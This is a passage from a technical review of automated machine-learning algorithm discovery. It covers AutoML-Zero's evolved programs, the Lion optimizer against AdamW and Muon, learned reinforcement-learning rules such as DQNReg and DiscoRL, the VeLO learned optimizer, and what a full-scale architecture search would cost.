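| Lines in Setup, Predict and Learn | Exactly 21, 3 and 9 | At most 21, 21 and 45 | At most 21, 21 and 45 |
| Processor cores | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs reported | 1 | 20 | 30 per condition |

According to the paper's introduction, the first experiment also started from empty programs, but according to its supplement, it started from random ones. The supplement is probably right, because program lengths were fixed, so the search could not have added lines to an empty program.

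### The rediscovered network

To be sure that a good solution existed, Real and colleagues generated the correct answers with a "teacher", a two-layer network with random weights. For an input *x* of eight numbers, the answer is

$$L(x) = u \cdot \max(0, Mx)$$

where *M* is a random 8-by-8 matrix and *u* is a random vector. The search had to find a program that learns to give the same answers.

Predict had three lines, and each could use only the three operations a two-layer network needs: multiplying a matrix by a vector, taking the larger entry at each position of two vectors, and multiplying two vectors to get a single number. With four scalar, eight vector and two matrix addresses, there are 896 possible instructions and therefore only about 720 million possible Predict functions. With the full list of operations, there would be about 2×10<sup>13</sup> possible three-line functions.

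The researchers had excluded derivatives, but the eight operations for Learn included the step function, which is the derivative of the maximum in Predict, so the search got that one ready-made. Even so, nine lines of Learn have about 7×10<sup>28</sup> versions, and random search found no solution. Evolution found this program, shown here without its redundant lines:

```
Setup:    m1 = random matrix     # first-layer weights, almost zero
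          v4 = random vector     # second-layer weights, close to zero
          s3 = 4.1               # learning rate
Predict:  v6 = dot(m1, v0)       # sum at each hidden unit
          v7 = maximum(0, v6)    # negative sums become zero
          s1 = dot(v7, v4)       # prediction
Learn:    v3 = step(v6)          # 1 for units that are on, 0 for off
          s1 = s0 - s1           # error
          s2 = s1 * s3           # error times learning rate
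          v2 = s2 * v3           # the same, for units that are on
          v3 = v2 * v4           # times the second-layer weights
          m0 = outer(v3, v0)     # times the inputs
          m1 = m1 + m0           # adjust the first layer
          v4 = v2 + v4           # adjust the second layer
```

The hidden units are the ones between the two layers. A unit is on if its sum is positive.

### One training example by hand

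A smaller network has two inputs and two hidden units. The input is (1, 2) and the correct answer is 2. The first hidden unit has weights (1, 0.5), the second has (1, −1), and the second-layer weights are (0.5, 1). The learning rate is 0.1, because 4.1 would overshoot by a large margin with weights this large.

| Line | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sums | 1×1 + 0.5×2 and 1×1 − 1×2 | (2, −1) |
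| After the maximum | Negative sum becomes zero | (2, 0) |
| Prediction | 2×0.5 + 0×1 | 1 |
| On/off pattern | First unit on, second off | (1, 0) |
| Scaled error | (2 − 1) × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scaled error, units that are on | 0.1 × (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Times second-layer weights | (0.1×0.5, 0×1) | (0.05, 0) |
| First-layer change, first unit | 0.05 × (1, 2) | (0.05, 0.1) |
| New first-layer weights, first unit | (1, 0.5) + (0.05, 0.1) | (1.05, 0.6) |
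| New second-layer weights | (0.5, 1) + (0.1, 0) | (0.6, 1) |

The second unit's weights stay the same because that unit is off. On the same input, the first unit's sum is now 1.05 + 1.2 = 2.25 and the prediction is 2.25 × 0.6 = 1.35, which is closer to 2.

The first-layer update is exactly what backpropagation prescribes. The program starts from the error, multiplies it by the weight that connects each hidden unit to the output, blocks it at units that are off, and multiplies it by the input. The second-layer update is only an approximation. If *e* is the error, η the learning rate, *h* the values of the hidden units after the maximum and *s* their on/off pattern, the two versions are

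$$\Delta w_{\text{exact}} = \eta\, e\, h \qquad\qquad \Delta w_{\text{evolved}} = \eta\, e\, s$$

In the example, the exact gradient would have changed the first weight by 0.2 instead of 0.1, because that weight's unit has a value of 2. The new prediction would have been 1.575. The approximation still works because *h* is never negative, so each second-layer weight moves in the right direction, but by an amount that doesn't depend on how active its unit is.

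The search space included the exact update, which takes nine lines, the length the researchers fixed for Learn. The evolved version takes eight. The evolved program therefore implements backpropagation through the hidden layer, but not quite gradient descent on the whole network.

### Why the number of tasks mattered

The teacher has 72 weights, 64 in the matrix and eight in the vector. When the search tested programs on a single teacher, evolution produced code that contained the teacher's formula and its weights. With 100 teachers, no single set of weights fits them all, so the Learn function has to find the weights from the examples.

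Only a quarter of the workers in this experiment used 100 tasks with up to 100,000 training examples each. The others used 22, 5 or 1, which made their tests quicker but less demanding.

The paper reports a single run of this experiment, so it gives no success rate. The run shows that evolution can assemble backpropagation when the data require a two-layer network and the available operations include little beyond what backpropagation needs. It is weak evidence that evolution would have invented the network without those hints.

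### The evolved image classifier

For the image experiment, the researchers removed most of the hints. The best program from the 20 runs is a bilinear model rather than a standard neural network. It works with products of pairs of features.

**Noise.** The program makes two copies of the input *x*, adding a random vector *u* to one and subtracting it from the other:

$$a = x + u \qquad b = x - u$$

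Real and colleagues suspect that the noise makes the training pictures harder to memorise. The Learn function draws the noise and doesn't run during validation, so the program reuses the last draw for every new picture.

**Products of features.** The output is

$$o = a^{\mathsf T} W b$$

which multiplies every entry of *a* by every entry of *b* and adds up the products with weights from the matrix *W*. A linear model can only weigh the features one at a time. Suppose there are two features, each either 1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they match. No weighted sum of the two features separates the classes, but their product does, since it is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't.

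**Normalised gradient.** The slope of the loss with respect to *W* is, apart from its sign, the error times the matrix of products *ab*<sup>T</sup>. The program divides this by the size of the matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) before adding it to the weights. For an input of (1, 2) with no noise and an error of 0.5, the products are 1, 2, 2 and 4 and the matrix has size 5, so the weights change by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. With the same error, an input of (10, 20) would give products 100 times as large but the same changes, so a few pictures with large values can't dominate training.

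In the paper's formula, the program also divides by the size of the error, which would make every update equally long. The raw code leaves the error out of the divisor, so a larger error still causes a larger update.

**Accumulated weights.** To classify new pictures, the program uses the sum of the weights from every training step instead of only the latest weights. If a weight was 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 after three steps, the program uses 1.8. People usually take the average, 0.6, which smooths out the effect of the last few examples. The sum works just as well here because dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change which class the program picks.

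The program relies on the fixed test procedure to switch between the two sets of weights. At the end of Predict, it replaces the current weights with the accumulated ones. During training, Learn always runs next and puts the current weights back. Learn never runs during validation, so the accumulated weights stay in place after the first picture.

### How good the classifier is

Real and colleagues compared the best evolved program with two hand-designed baselines on tasks that involved telling two classes of full-size pictures apart. They first tuned each baseline, using as much computation as they had spent evolving and tuning the program.

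| Test data | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

On CIFAR-10, the evolved program makes about 10% fewer mistakes than the two-layer network. The 1.84-point difference is far larger than the variation between random seeds, which was under 0.2 points. The program evolved only on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, so its lead on the other three datasets suggests that it is a better learning algorithm in general, not just on the tasks it evolved on.

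However, the baselines are weak by modern standards. Random designs from the DARTS space average about 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, while the evolved program gets 84% when distinguishing only two.

The 84.06% also comes from the best of 20 runs. On pairs of classes that the search had not used, 13 of the 20 programs did better than a two-layer network.

To find out what each technique contributed, the researchers removed one at a time, retuned the constants and measured the validation accuracy again:

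| Removed from the program | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Noise | −0.16 |
| Products of features | −1.46 |
| Normalised gradient | −1.20 |
| Accumulated weights | −4.11 |

Accumulating weights matters most. Without it, the program would probably be less accurate than the two-layer network, which doesn't use the technique. Real and colleagues also added each of the four techniques to simpler algorithms and found that they helped there too. They give no score for a two-layer network with accumulated or averaged weights, so some of the program's lead may come from this one old technique.

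All of these techniques were already known. For their competition entry, Real and colleagues matched most of their discoveries with earlier human work, including a 1992 paper by Polyak and Juditsky for weight averaging and a 2015 paper by Hazan and others for normalised gradients. The competition accepted rediscoveries if people had considered the original result an achievement at the time. In the blog post they write, "We have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms."

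### Changing the task changes the algorithm

If evolution responds to the task, a different task should produce a different algorithm. To test this, Real and colleagues started populations with the rediscovered network, changed the training conditions and looked for new techniques. They ran each experiment 30 times with the change and 30 times without it as a control.

When programs trained on only 80 pictures, each repeated 100 times, memorising was easy. In 8 of 30 runs under these conditions, evolution began adding random noise to the hidden units, so the network's response to the same picture varied. With 800 pictures, this happened in none of 30 runs. In one evolved program, the noise averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so about nine times in ten it lowers a unit's sum and makes the unit less likely to turn on. This resembles dropout, a standard technique that switches off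 random units during training.

If the number of pictures had made no difference, the chance of all eight cases falling in the small-data group would have been about 0.2%. Real and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0005, which is lower than this calculation supports, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. In the blog post, they compare the result to a machine that invents a hammer when someone shows it nails. The search found the technique in about a quarter of the small-data runs.

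**Short training.** When programs could make only ten passes through 800 training pictures, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls during training. Only 3 of 30 control runs, which allowed 100 passes, did the same. People also lower the learning rate during training, so that large steps make fast progress at first and small ones later settle on good values. One evolved program does this in an unusual way. It starts with a learning rate of 0.37 and replaces it with its own arctangent after every example. The arctangent of a small positive number is slightly smaller than the number, so the rate drops to about 0.043 after one pass and 0.014 after ten. The rate eventually falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, which is much slower than the nearly exponential decay the paper describes.

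When the search used all ten CIFAR-10 classes, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the network's own weights, compared with none of the 30 runs that used two classes. Real and colleagues write that they do not know why.

These results are more convincing than the single run that found backpropagation, because the controls show that the training conditions caused the changes. The results also show how much a search can do with a tenth of the cores when it has a good starting point. But that starting point was a complete, working network, so none of the adaptations evolved from scratch.

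### What the programs could not express

Real and colleagues acknowledge that AutoML-Zero's search space can't represent convolution or batch normalisation, two techniques that were crucial to the best image networks of the time. *Beyond Neural Architecture Search*, an article on deeplearning.ai, greatly overstates the size of this space when it claims that AutoML-Zero finds any algorithm that can learn using high-school mathematics.

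Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of examples, but an AutoML-Zero program processes only one example at a time. Convolution applies the same few weights at every position in a picture, and doing that would need loops or special instructions. Convolution wouldn't have helped on the search tasks anyway, because the random matrix that shrinks each picture mixes all the pixels together, so neighbouring numbers no longer come from neighbouring parts of the picture.

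### Constants that only worked on the search tasks

The researchers had to tune the evolved programs for full-size pictures, because an algorithm usually needs different settings for a different dataset. Before the final test, they tried multiplying each constant in a program by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000 and kept the combination that scored best on validation data. The bilinear program has only three constants, and a few hundred trials were enough.

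This didn't work for every program, because some computed their settings within a larger calculation. In one case, the learning rate was the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the search tasks. If the entries of such a vector are around 1, its length is about 4 with 16 features but about 55 with 3,072, so the learning rate would be about 14 times too high on full-size pictures and accuracy could drop dramatically.

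Evolution did not select against this, since the score never depended on other datasets. Real and colleagues fixed it by reading the code, finding the line responsible and replacing it with a constant they could tune, a process they describe as time-consuming. Although nobody had to understand these programs for the search to find them, people had to understand them before they could use them on anything else.

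### How people worked out what the code does

Raw evolved code is hard to read. Nine of the bilinear program's 26 lines have no effect on its predictions. One, for example, sets a vector that no other line uses. An automatic check removed those nine by tracing which calculations lead to the final prediction. The raw program for ten classes has about 50 lines.

The researchers then guessed which of the remaining lines mattered. For the adaptations, they looked for code that reappeared in separate runs, reasoning that evolution would be unlikely to produce the same useless code repeatedly. They called such repetition convergent evolution, a term from biology.

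The researchers then tested their guesses by removing a piece of code and measuring how much worse the program did, then adding the piece to simpler programs to see if it helped. They removed six pieces of the bilinear program in turn, four of which were the techniques described above. Removing the other two made no significant difference, so the researchers deleted them from the published version. One line they deleted while simplifying the code took the sine of the error, which is almost the same as the error itself when the error is small.

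Through this process, the researchers could explain how the program works, and to some extent why, because they recognised each of its techniques from existing work. When they didn't recognise a technique, as with the ten-class learning rate, they could show that evolution favoured it but couldn't explain why.

### Later work with the same kind of program

Some later projects improved the search itself. Gillard and colleagues (2023) reused AutoML-Zero's search space to study how to detect equivalent programs. *MOAZ* (Guha, Ao and colleagues, 2023) presents a multi-objective version, which selects programs by more than one score.

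*Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) adapted AutoML-Zero to evolve programs that control a simulated four-legged robot. This version, AutoRobotics-Zero, keeps the list of instructions and the small memory but drops the separate Learn function. One function runs at the start, and another chooses the robot's next movement by turning 37 measurements into target angles for 12 motors. Evolution can also create up to six further functions, each of which runs only when one number in memory is smaller than another. This relaxes a limit that Real and colleagues had identified in AutoML-Zero, whose programs can't call functions of their own.

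The robot has to walk forward at one metre per second. At a random moment, all the motors in one randomly chosen leg go limp. The program gets no signal of this, so it has to infer the change from how the robot moves and adapt, with no correct answers or rewards to learn from during the walk.

Kelly and colleagues scored programs on both walking and staying upright. Because a robot can stay upright by standing still, they gave zero on both scores to any program that stayed up for a long time without making much progress. The evolved programs were smaller than two kinds of neural network and kept walking after a leg failed, which the networks did not learn to do reliably even after extensive tuning. These results, all from simulation, show that the program format is useful for control, but not that a search can find better ways of learning from labelled data than people have found.

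The idea was also applied to problems further from machine learning. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) searches for programs that calculate mathematical functions, and *AlphaEvolve* (2021), unrelated to the later Google DeepMind system of the same name, searches for signals that predict investment returns.

The aim of starting from almost nothing has had less influence. *RL4RLA* (2026), which searches for linear algebra algorithms, traces automated algorithm discovery from AutoML-Zero through later searches for faster matrix multiplication and sorting. It says this early work established that "structured search with inductive bias enables better algorithm discovery". An inductive bias is a built-in assumption about what good solutions look like, and Real and colleagues had tried to minimise such assumptions.

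## Searches for optimizers and reinforcement learning rules

After AutoML-Zero, several of its researchers worked on searches that started from existing methods instead of empty programs. These searches changed only one part of the learning algorithm, such as the optimizer, the rule that turns the slopes from backpropagation into changes to the weights. People still supplied the network, the training loop and backpropagation.

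### AdamW, the usual optimizer

Most large networks train with a hand-designed optimizer called AdamW. For each weight *w*, it keeps one running average of the slope *g* and another of the slope's square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda w_{t-1}\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate. The average *m*, called momentum, smooths out the differences between batches of examples. Dividing by the square root of *v* shortens the steps for weights whose slopes vary a lot. The term λ*w*, called weight decay, pulls each weight slightly towards zero, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. (A small correction for the first few steps is left out here.)

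### The search that found Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote AdamW as a program of nine instructions and started with a population of 1,000 copies of it. The search again used aging evolution, this time choosing each parent from a sample of only two programs. Each mutation inserted an instruction, deleted one or changed one argument. The instructions came from a list of 45 mathematical functions.

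The search scores a program by using it to train a small network, which takes up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU V2 chips. One search ran on 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but it had to test only about a tenth of them because the rest were equivalent to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues ran five searches starting from AdamW, then another round starting from the best program so far, and put the total at about 3,000 TPU-days. This matches ten searches of 300 TPU-days each, so the total probably leaves out the larger tests that followed.

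They also ran two controls with four times as much computation as the evolutionary search. One tuned only AdamW's constants, and the other generated random programs. Evolution did significantly better than both, so the gain on these small tasks came from changing the program, not just tuning its constants. In a separate test of over two million random programs, even the best was much worse than AdamW.

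A program that trains a small network well may fail on a large one, and the real tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than the search tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the search task, then tested only those that beat the baseline on one 100 times larger. In half of 50 runs, early in the search, the programs began to do worse on larger tasks while their scores on the search tasks were still rising.

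### From the evolved program to Lion

About 70% of the instructions in programs late in the search had no effect, and the software removed them automatically. In the winning program, these three lines did most of the remaining work (rewritten here as ordinary arithmetic):

```
m = 0.101*g + 0.899*v       # average used for this step
v = -0.109*g + 1.109*m      # average kept for the next step
update = m / sqrt(m*m)      # 1 if m is positive, -1 if negative
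```

The third line is a roundabout way of taking the sign of *m*. Substituting the first line into the second shows that *v* is just another running average, which keeps 0.899 × 1.109 = 0.997 of its old value at each step. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99. This shortens the average's memory from roughly 330 steps to 100, so the published rule is not quite the evolved one. They also deleted an arcsine and a step that limited the size of the slopes, after finding that neither improved the results. The final rule, Lion, is

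$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

Suppose a weight's slope alternates between 3 and −1. Its average is 1 and the average of its square is 5, so AdamW moves the weight by about 1/√5, or 0.45, times the learning rate. Under Lion, *c* alternates between about 1.2 and 0.8, which are both positive, so the weight moves by the full learning rate every time. Lion's steps are larger overall, so it needs a lower learning rate than AdamW.

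Earlier optimizers, such as signSGD in 2018, had also used the sign of the slope. Lion's less familiar feature is that it uses two different averages, one for the current step and one to carry forward. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a single average, the accuracy of one image network fell from 79.46% to about 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.89%.

### What Chen and colleagues reported

The gains were largest for vision transformers, which apply the Transformer architecture to images. One of them reached 77.44% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.48% with AdamW. When the training images were altered more heavily, which also helps against memorising, the gap shrank to 0.65 points (80.77% against 80.12%). For a ResNet, the gap was only 0.11 points. Lion also matched AdamW's results with up to five times less computation when training on a much larger image collection, and with 2.3 times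 fewer steps when training an image generator.

The results for language models were mixed. Some smaller models learned up to twice as fast with Lion. Models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights did slightly better on a set of language tasks when trained with Lion than with Adafactor, another hand-designed optimizer. However, they were no better at predicting the next word, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is arguably the more reliable measure.

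Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. One vision transformer that needed at least 16 chips with AdamW needed only eight with Lion. Google uses Lion to train a model for its search advertising.

### Lion against a properly tuned AdamW

New optimizers often look better than they are because their inventors tune them more carefully than the methods they compare them with. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) calls this a familiarity advantage. It notes that when the developers of the optimizer Sophia compared it with AdamW and Lion on a language model with 355 million weights, Sophia performed best and AdamW did slightly better than Lion.

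Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimizers separately on language models with 130 million to 520 million weights. They changed one setting at a time until no change gave a significant improvement. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion but 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. They also showed that AdamW was a weak baseline in a widely copied training recipe, where raising its learning rate alone doubled training speed.

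Wen and colleagues measure speed by how much data each optimizer needs to reach the same loss:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{data AdamW needs}}{\text{data the other optimizer needs}}$$

By this measure Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it did worse relative to AdamW as model size increased. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that Lion benefits from larger batches, as Chen and colleagues also found. In the 2025 paper's experiments, many optimizers beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW narrowed the gap with some of them in longer runs.

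For language models, the search seems to have produced an optimizer that performs about as well as AdamW and uses less memory. This is useful, but it falls short of the twofold speed-up that the smaller experiments suggested.

### Muon, an optimizer designed by people

In the same comparison, the fastest optimizers all treated a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. One of these is Muon, which people designed and released in 2024. It keeps momentum as usual, then makes the update equally strong in every direction.

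For example, take the update matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and the input (1, −1) into (1, −1), so it acts three times as strongly in the first direction as in the second. Muon replaces it with a matrix that acts equally strongly in both, here

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Lion would take the sign of each entry, which gives a matrix of four ones. That matrix turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) but (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the second direction disappears from the update. Muon approximates its result with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

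Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten language tasks, compared with 67.15% for the one trained with AdamW. From their fitted curves, they predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights if training used 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight.

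Others are more positive about Muon in large models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from Nvidia, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) report that Muon and another matrix-based optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an estimate that Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW at this scale, and notes that the Kimi K2 language models use it. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites a similar estimate, but also a finding that the savings in data shrink as models grow. It is therefore still unclear how large Muon's advantage is in the largest models.

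The answer also depends on whether the optimizers are compared with equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on small language and image models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language because the standard version of Muon spent over half of the training time on its own calculations. Wen and colleagues say that a good implementation can keep this extra work below 10%. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), Muon and SOAP reached a loss 18% lower than AdamW's, but each pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP.

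Even with these reservations, people improved on AdamW more than the Lion search did, at least for language models. This doesn't prove that people are better at designing optimizers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 45 functions were not enough to build advanced methods such as Shampoo, an earlier matrix-based optimizer, and that the search favoured rules similar to those already in use. With a wider set of functions, evolution might have found something closer to Muon, but someone would first have had to realize that the set should include matrix operations.

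### Evolved losses for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives rewards. One common method, DQN, trains a network to predict the value *Q* of each action, meaning the total future reward it will lead to. The error in a prediction is

$$\delta = Q(s_t,a_t) - \big(r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1},a)\big)$$

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action and *r* the reward. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and *Q*<sub>targ</sub> is an older copy of the network. DQN uses δ² as its loss.

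Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a better loss, again with aging evolution. Their programs could have up to 20 operations, including ready-made neural networks. Each program calculated a loss, gradient descent trained an agent on it, and the agent's average reward during training was the program's fitness. A search tested about 20,000 programs and took roughly three days on 300 processors.

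Evolution found the DQN loss when the population started with random programs and trained on two control tasks. When it trained only on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it found the same formula without the discount, which that task evidently did not need. As in AutoML-Zero, the search rediscovered a general rule only when the tasks required one.

Starting from DQN raised the final training score by 40% compared with starting from random programs. It also led to a new loss, DQNReg:

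$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s_t,a_t)$$

The extra term raises the loss for high predictions, which counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate how much reward an action will bring. If the target in the large brackets above stays fixed, the loss is lowest when *Q* is 0.05 below it. The target comes from predictions that are also too low, so the shortfall can build up over many steps. This helps explain why DQNReg's predictions stayed well below the true values in the tests. The agent can still act well, because it only has to rank its actions correctly.

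Although the search had used only simple tasks without images, DQNReg also did well on four Atari video games. In RoadRunner it scored 65,516, while the best of three standard methods scored 44,127. However, Co-Reyes and colleagues took the scores for the standard methods from earlier papers instead of running those methods under the same conditions. They also point out that researchers were already exploring similar ways to restrain the predictions.

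### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, the strongest learned rule for reinforcement learning, was found through gradient descent rather than evolution. *disco rl*, the project page for the *Nature* paper by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), describes a neural network that determines how an agent should update its behaviour and predictions. The program improves the network by calculating how a small change in its weights would affect the reward agents collect after learning from it. The abstract reprinted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* refers to "a population of agents", but these agents supply experience and don't mutate or compete to survive.

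Co-Reyes and colleagues decided in advance that their agents would predict the value of an action. DiscoRL also learns what its agents should predict, an approach that Oh and others introduced in 2020 in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Some of the resulting predictions signal that a large reward is coming, and others signal how varied the agent's future actions will be.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57, a version of the discovered rule, scored 13.86 on the Atari benchmark, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an interquartile mean, the average after leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results. On the usual scale for these games, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

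Disco57 learned from Atari games, but it also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack. These three game benchmarks were not part of its training, so they are a better test of whether the rule is general. A second version, Disco103, learned from a wider range of environments and did better. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in the future. DiscoRL is better evidence for this than DQNReg, but it supports automated design in general rather than evolution in particular.

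### VeLO, an optimizer held in a neural network

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the optimizer's formula with neural networks. A small network with four units in each hidden layer calculates the change to each of the model's weights from that weight's recent slopes and other information. A larger network sets the small network's weights separately for each part of the model. Its inputs include the current loss and the fraction of training completed.

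The researchers trained VeLO with evolution strategies, which differs from evolutionary search despite the name. There is no population of competing designs. The method makes small random changes to the optimizer's own weights, measures how well each version trains a model, and uses the results to estimate a slope for gradient descent. With a single weight θ and a small change ε, the estimate is

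$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{L(\theta+\varepsilon)-L(\theta-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}$$

If raising θ by 0.1 gives a final loss of 2.0 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 2.2, the slope is about −1, so θ should go up. Ordinary backpropagation through a whole training run would be unstable, because tiny changes in an optimizer can drastically change training.

Metz and colleagues used 1,000 to 4,000 TPU-based accelerators for about four weeks and report using around 4,000 TPU-months in total. That is about 120,000 TPU-days, or 40 times the figure for Lion, although the chips may differ. The training tasks covered many kinds of models, including other learned optimizers.

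Without any tuning, VeLO trained the models in all 83 small test tasks faster than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, did with a tuned learning rate. On about half of the tasks, it was more than four times as fast. It also did well on some kinds of models that it had never trained. It did worse on models much larger than those it had learned from, and fell behind tuned optimizers above about 500 million weights. With an 8-billion-weight language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor. It also did badly in runs longer than about 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

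In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO independently on four larger tasks. They found that it still needs a setting, because the user has to tell it how many steps training will take. On one task it reached the target loss in time only with the longer step count, and on another only with the shorter one. VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of the four tasks. On ImageNet its training loss was more than twice that of Adam, even though the researchers had left the standard optimizers at their default settings. They conclude that VeLO does not train faster than other optimizers and question whether it was worth the computation.

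### Readable rules and rules held in weights

A short formula lets people see why a rule works and when it might fail. Lion's formula, for example, shows that every step has the same size, so the learning rate has to be lower. People can also shorten such a rule, adjust its constants and add it to other software in a few lines of code.

VeLO has no such line to read, so Metz and colleagues had to study it through experiments. They found that it had learned to start training with small steps and shrink them again near the end, as people often do by hand. They also traced its failures on one language model to weights that kept growing. They couldn't correct this within the rule, so they added weight decay separately, which brought back a setting that someone has to tune.

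A network can represent rules too complicated for a short formula. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes a trade-off between the range of possible rules and their reliability, and says that learned optimizers take a lot of computation to train and are sensitive to the tasks they learned from. DiscoRL shows that the extra range can help, since its rule did better than the hand-designed ones on Atari. But no experiment covered here compares a formula and a network found with the same tasks and computation. Goldie, Wang and colleagues still reported a severe lack of comparisons between methods of learning such algorithms in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025).

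### Newer searched optimizers

Recent searches mostly look for readable rules. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolved optimizer that, like Lion, uses the sign of the slope but also keeps some of Adam's other terms. The paper presents this as independent support for Lion's approach. But it came more than two years after Lion, and the similarity is weaker evidence if the search's designers had already included the sign operation among the options. The search also tested optimizers for only 500 steps, which probably favoured the evolved optimizer's unusually short running averages.

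*OPTScientist* searches with several cooperating agents and limits their proposals to valid optimizer programs. The building blocks include momentum and an operation like the one Muon uses, so the search starts with an idea that the Lion search lacked.

In *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, Finkelstein and Brum (2026) build short formulas from the quantities that common optimizers already calculate. In 25 of 30 small tests, their search found a rule that beat the best tuned standard optimizer. These rules reduced the error by 44.47% overall, a figure that excludes the five tests where the search failed. The winning rules differed from test to test, so the results show that a search can fit an optimizer to a small problem, but they don't show that it has found a replacement for AdamW.

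## Whether designs found in small tests work in large models

Lion did well in small tests, but its performance relative to AdamW declined as language models got larger. Architecture searches carry the same risk, because testing thousands of designs at the size of a leading language model would take too much compute.

### What a full-scale search would cost

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, puts the largest known training run at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for xAI's language model Grok 4. Testing 20,000 candidates at that scale, as many as the AmoebaNet-A search tested, would take

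$$20{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{26} = 10^{31} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI also lists a data centre with the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip sustained 4×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, the data centre would take three weeks to finish one such training run and about 1,100 years to finish all 20,000.

The true total for the search is probably higher. Grok 4 already held the record for training compute in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), and Epoch AI estimates that the compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. After one more year at that rate, a single run would take 2.5×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the search would take 5×10<sup>31</sup>. Estimates for individual models are rough, though. When a developer publishes too little,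 Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Small tests take little compute. The FLOP needed to train a language model is commonly approximated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Training a model with 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens takes about 1.7×10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, so 20,000 such tests would take less than 1% of the compute used for Grok 4. But to be useful at Grok 4's scale, the winning design would have to keep its advantage through a three-million-fold increase in compute.

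AI companies run many small experiments for the same reason. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online publication Transformer, quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who says a company should be sure of its algorithm before it pays for a large run.

### How a ranking can reverse

Like any proxy task, a small test has to rank designs in the same order as the full-size task would.

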